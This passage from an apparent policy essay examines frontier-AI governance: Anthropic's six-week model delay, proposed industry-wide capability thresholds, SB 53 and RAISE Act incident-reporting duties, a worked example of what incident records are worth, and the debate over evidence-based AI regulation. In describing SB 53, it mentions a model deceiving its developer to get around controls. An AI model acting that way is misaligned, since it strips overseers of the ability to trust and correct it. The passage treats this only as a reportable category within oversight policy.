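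Anthropic's November delay is different, because no accident prompted it. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, announced it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called a six-week delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. But Amodei presented the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

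Companies can evidently respond within days, even when no rule requires it. We can't use these cases to estimate $s$, though, because companies announce when they act and may not announce when they don't. We also learn little from them about how anyone would respond to a better estimate of $p$. In most of them, the company had found a particular fault and resumed work once it thought it had fixed enough of it. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to pause for a long time because the estimated probability of catastrophe had risen from 5% to 15%.

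### Promises that cover the whole industry

Anthropic gave up its pledge partly because it would have had to act alone. By the end of November, the heads of both companies were proposing triggers that would apply to everyone. Amodei wants a law that stops companies from training or deploying models above ability levels set by a qualified agency unless safety has improved to match. He would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a waiting period of only 14 days, as Gangwar notes in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026).

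Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies should have to prove that their safeguards work whenever a model is about to pass a set level of ability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the levels on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and on other tests.

Neither proposal has a usable trigger yet. Amodei's essay gives no values for its thresholds. OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains models make by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't check the figures OpenAI has published, and the company left open how to enforce the limits. A law could contain the same ambiguity that Anthropic complained of in February, and more companies would have a reason to exploit it.

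### Laws that make companies report

Some laws already require companies to supply evidence. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a European code of practice require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic says policies like its own helped inspire all three.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. From 2027, the office will publish a yearly anonymised report on incidents, and the Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models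 and developers it covers. Those recommendations will change the law only if the legislature acts on them. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and allows 72 hours for reporting an incident.

Compulsory reporting can make a year without reported incidents informative. Suppose the chance of at least one serious incident in a year is 80% if the high-risk account is right and 40% if the low-risk account is right. If companies report every incident, a year without reports lowers the decision-maker's estimate from 10.05% to 5.1%, and she drops the costly policy. Knowing the year's record before she decides is worth about 1.9% of a year's world output. But if there is only an even chance that the state hears about a year's incidents, a year without reports lowers her estimate only to 8.6%. She then adopts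 the policy whatever the record shows, so the reports are worth nothing for this decision.

SB 53's definition of an incident may leave the record closer to the second case. Most of the events it covers involve death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. Lawyers could argue about whether the attack on Hugging Face qualifies. The department's yearly review doesn't cover this definition, so the legislature would have to widen the definition on its own initiative. Adding near misses would be sensible, since they are more common than disasters.

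### When does asking for evidence become delay?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that people can use a demand for evidence to avoid acting. They argue that too high a standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They cite the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s, when industries that stood to lose from regulation called for more research before governments acted.

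In the running example, the costly policy is worth adopting if the decision-maker is more than about 37% sure of the high-risk account. Suppose a legislature insists on being 90% sure. The 80% study can never make it more than 80% sure, so it commissions the study, rejects the policy whatever the result, and gains nothing. Its expected gain would have been 5.1 if it had acted on its original estimate without the study, and 8.5 if it had used the study with the 37% threshold.

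*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani et al., *Science*, 2025) argues that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence, for example through testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author, thinks estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) accepts forecasts, models and the history of other industries as evidence, along with harms that have already happened, and draws lessons from tobacco and fossil fuels.

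So the two sides recommend many of the same things. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell list 15 goals for regulation that would help people find and study risks, including independent assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They argue that these should come first, and Bommasani and colleagues could support most of the list. Such duties are also among the cheapest AI policies. On the illustrative figures used earlier, the benefits of reporting duties exceed their costs if the risk is above 0.03% per decade, even without counting the value of what people learn from the reports.

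Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell fear that governments will wait for proof that companies have little reason to supply, while Bommasani and colleagues also worry about laws based on hype. People who ask for more evidence can address the first worry by saying what finding would change their minds and what they would then support. Legislators who think it is too early for strict rules could do this before California publishes its first incident report in 2027.
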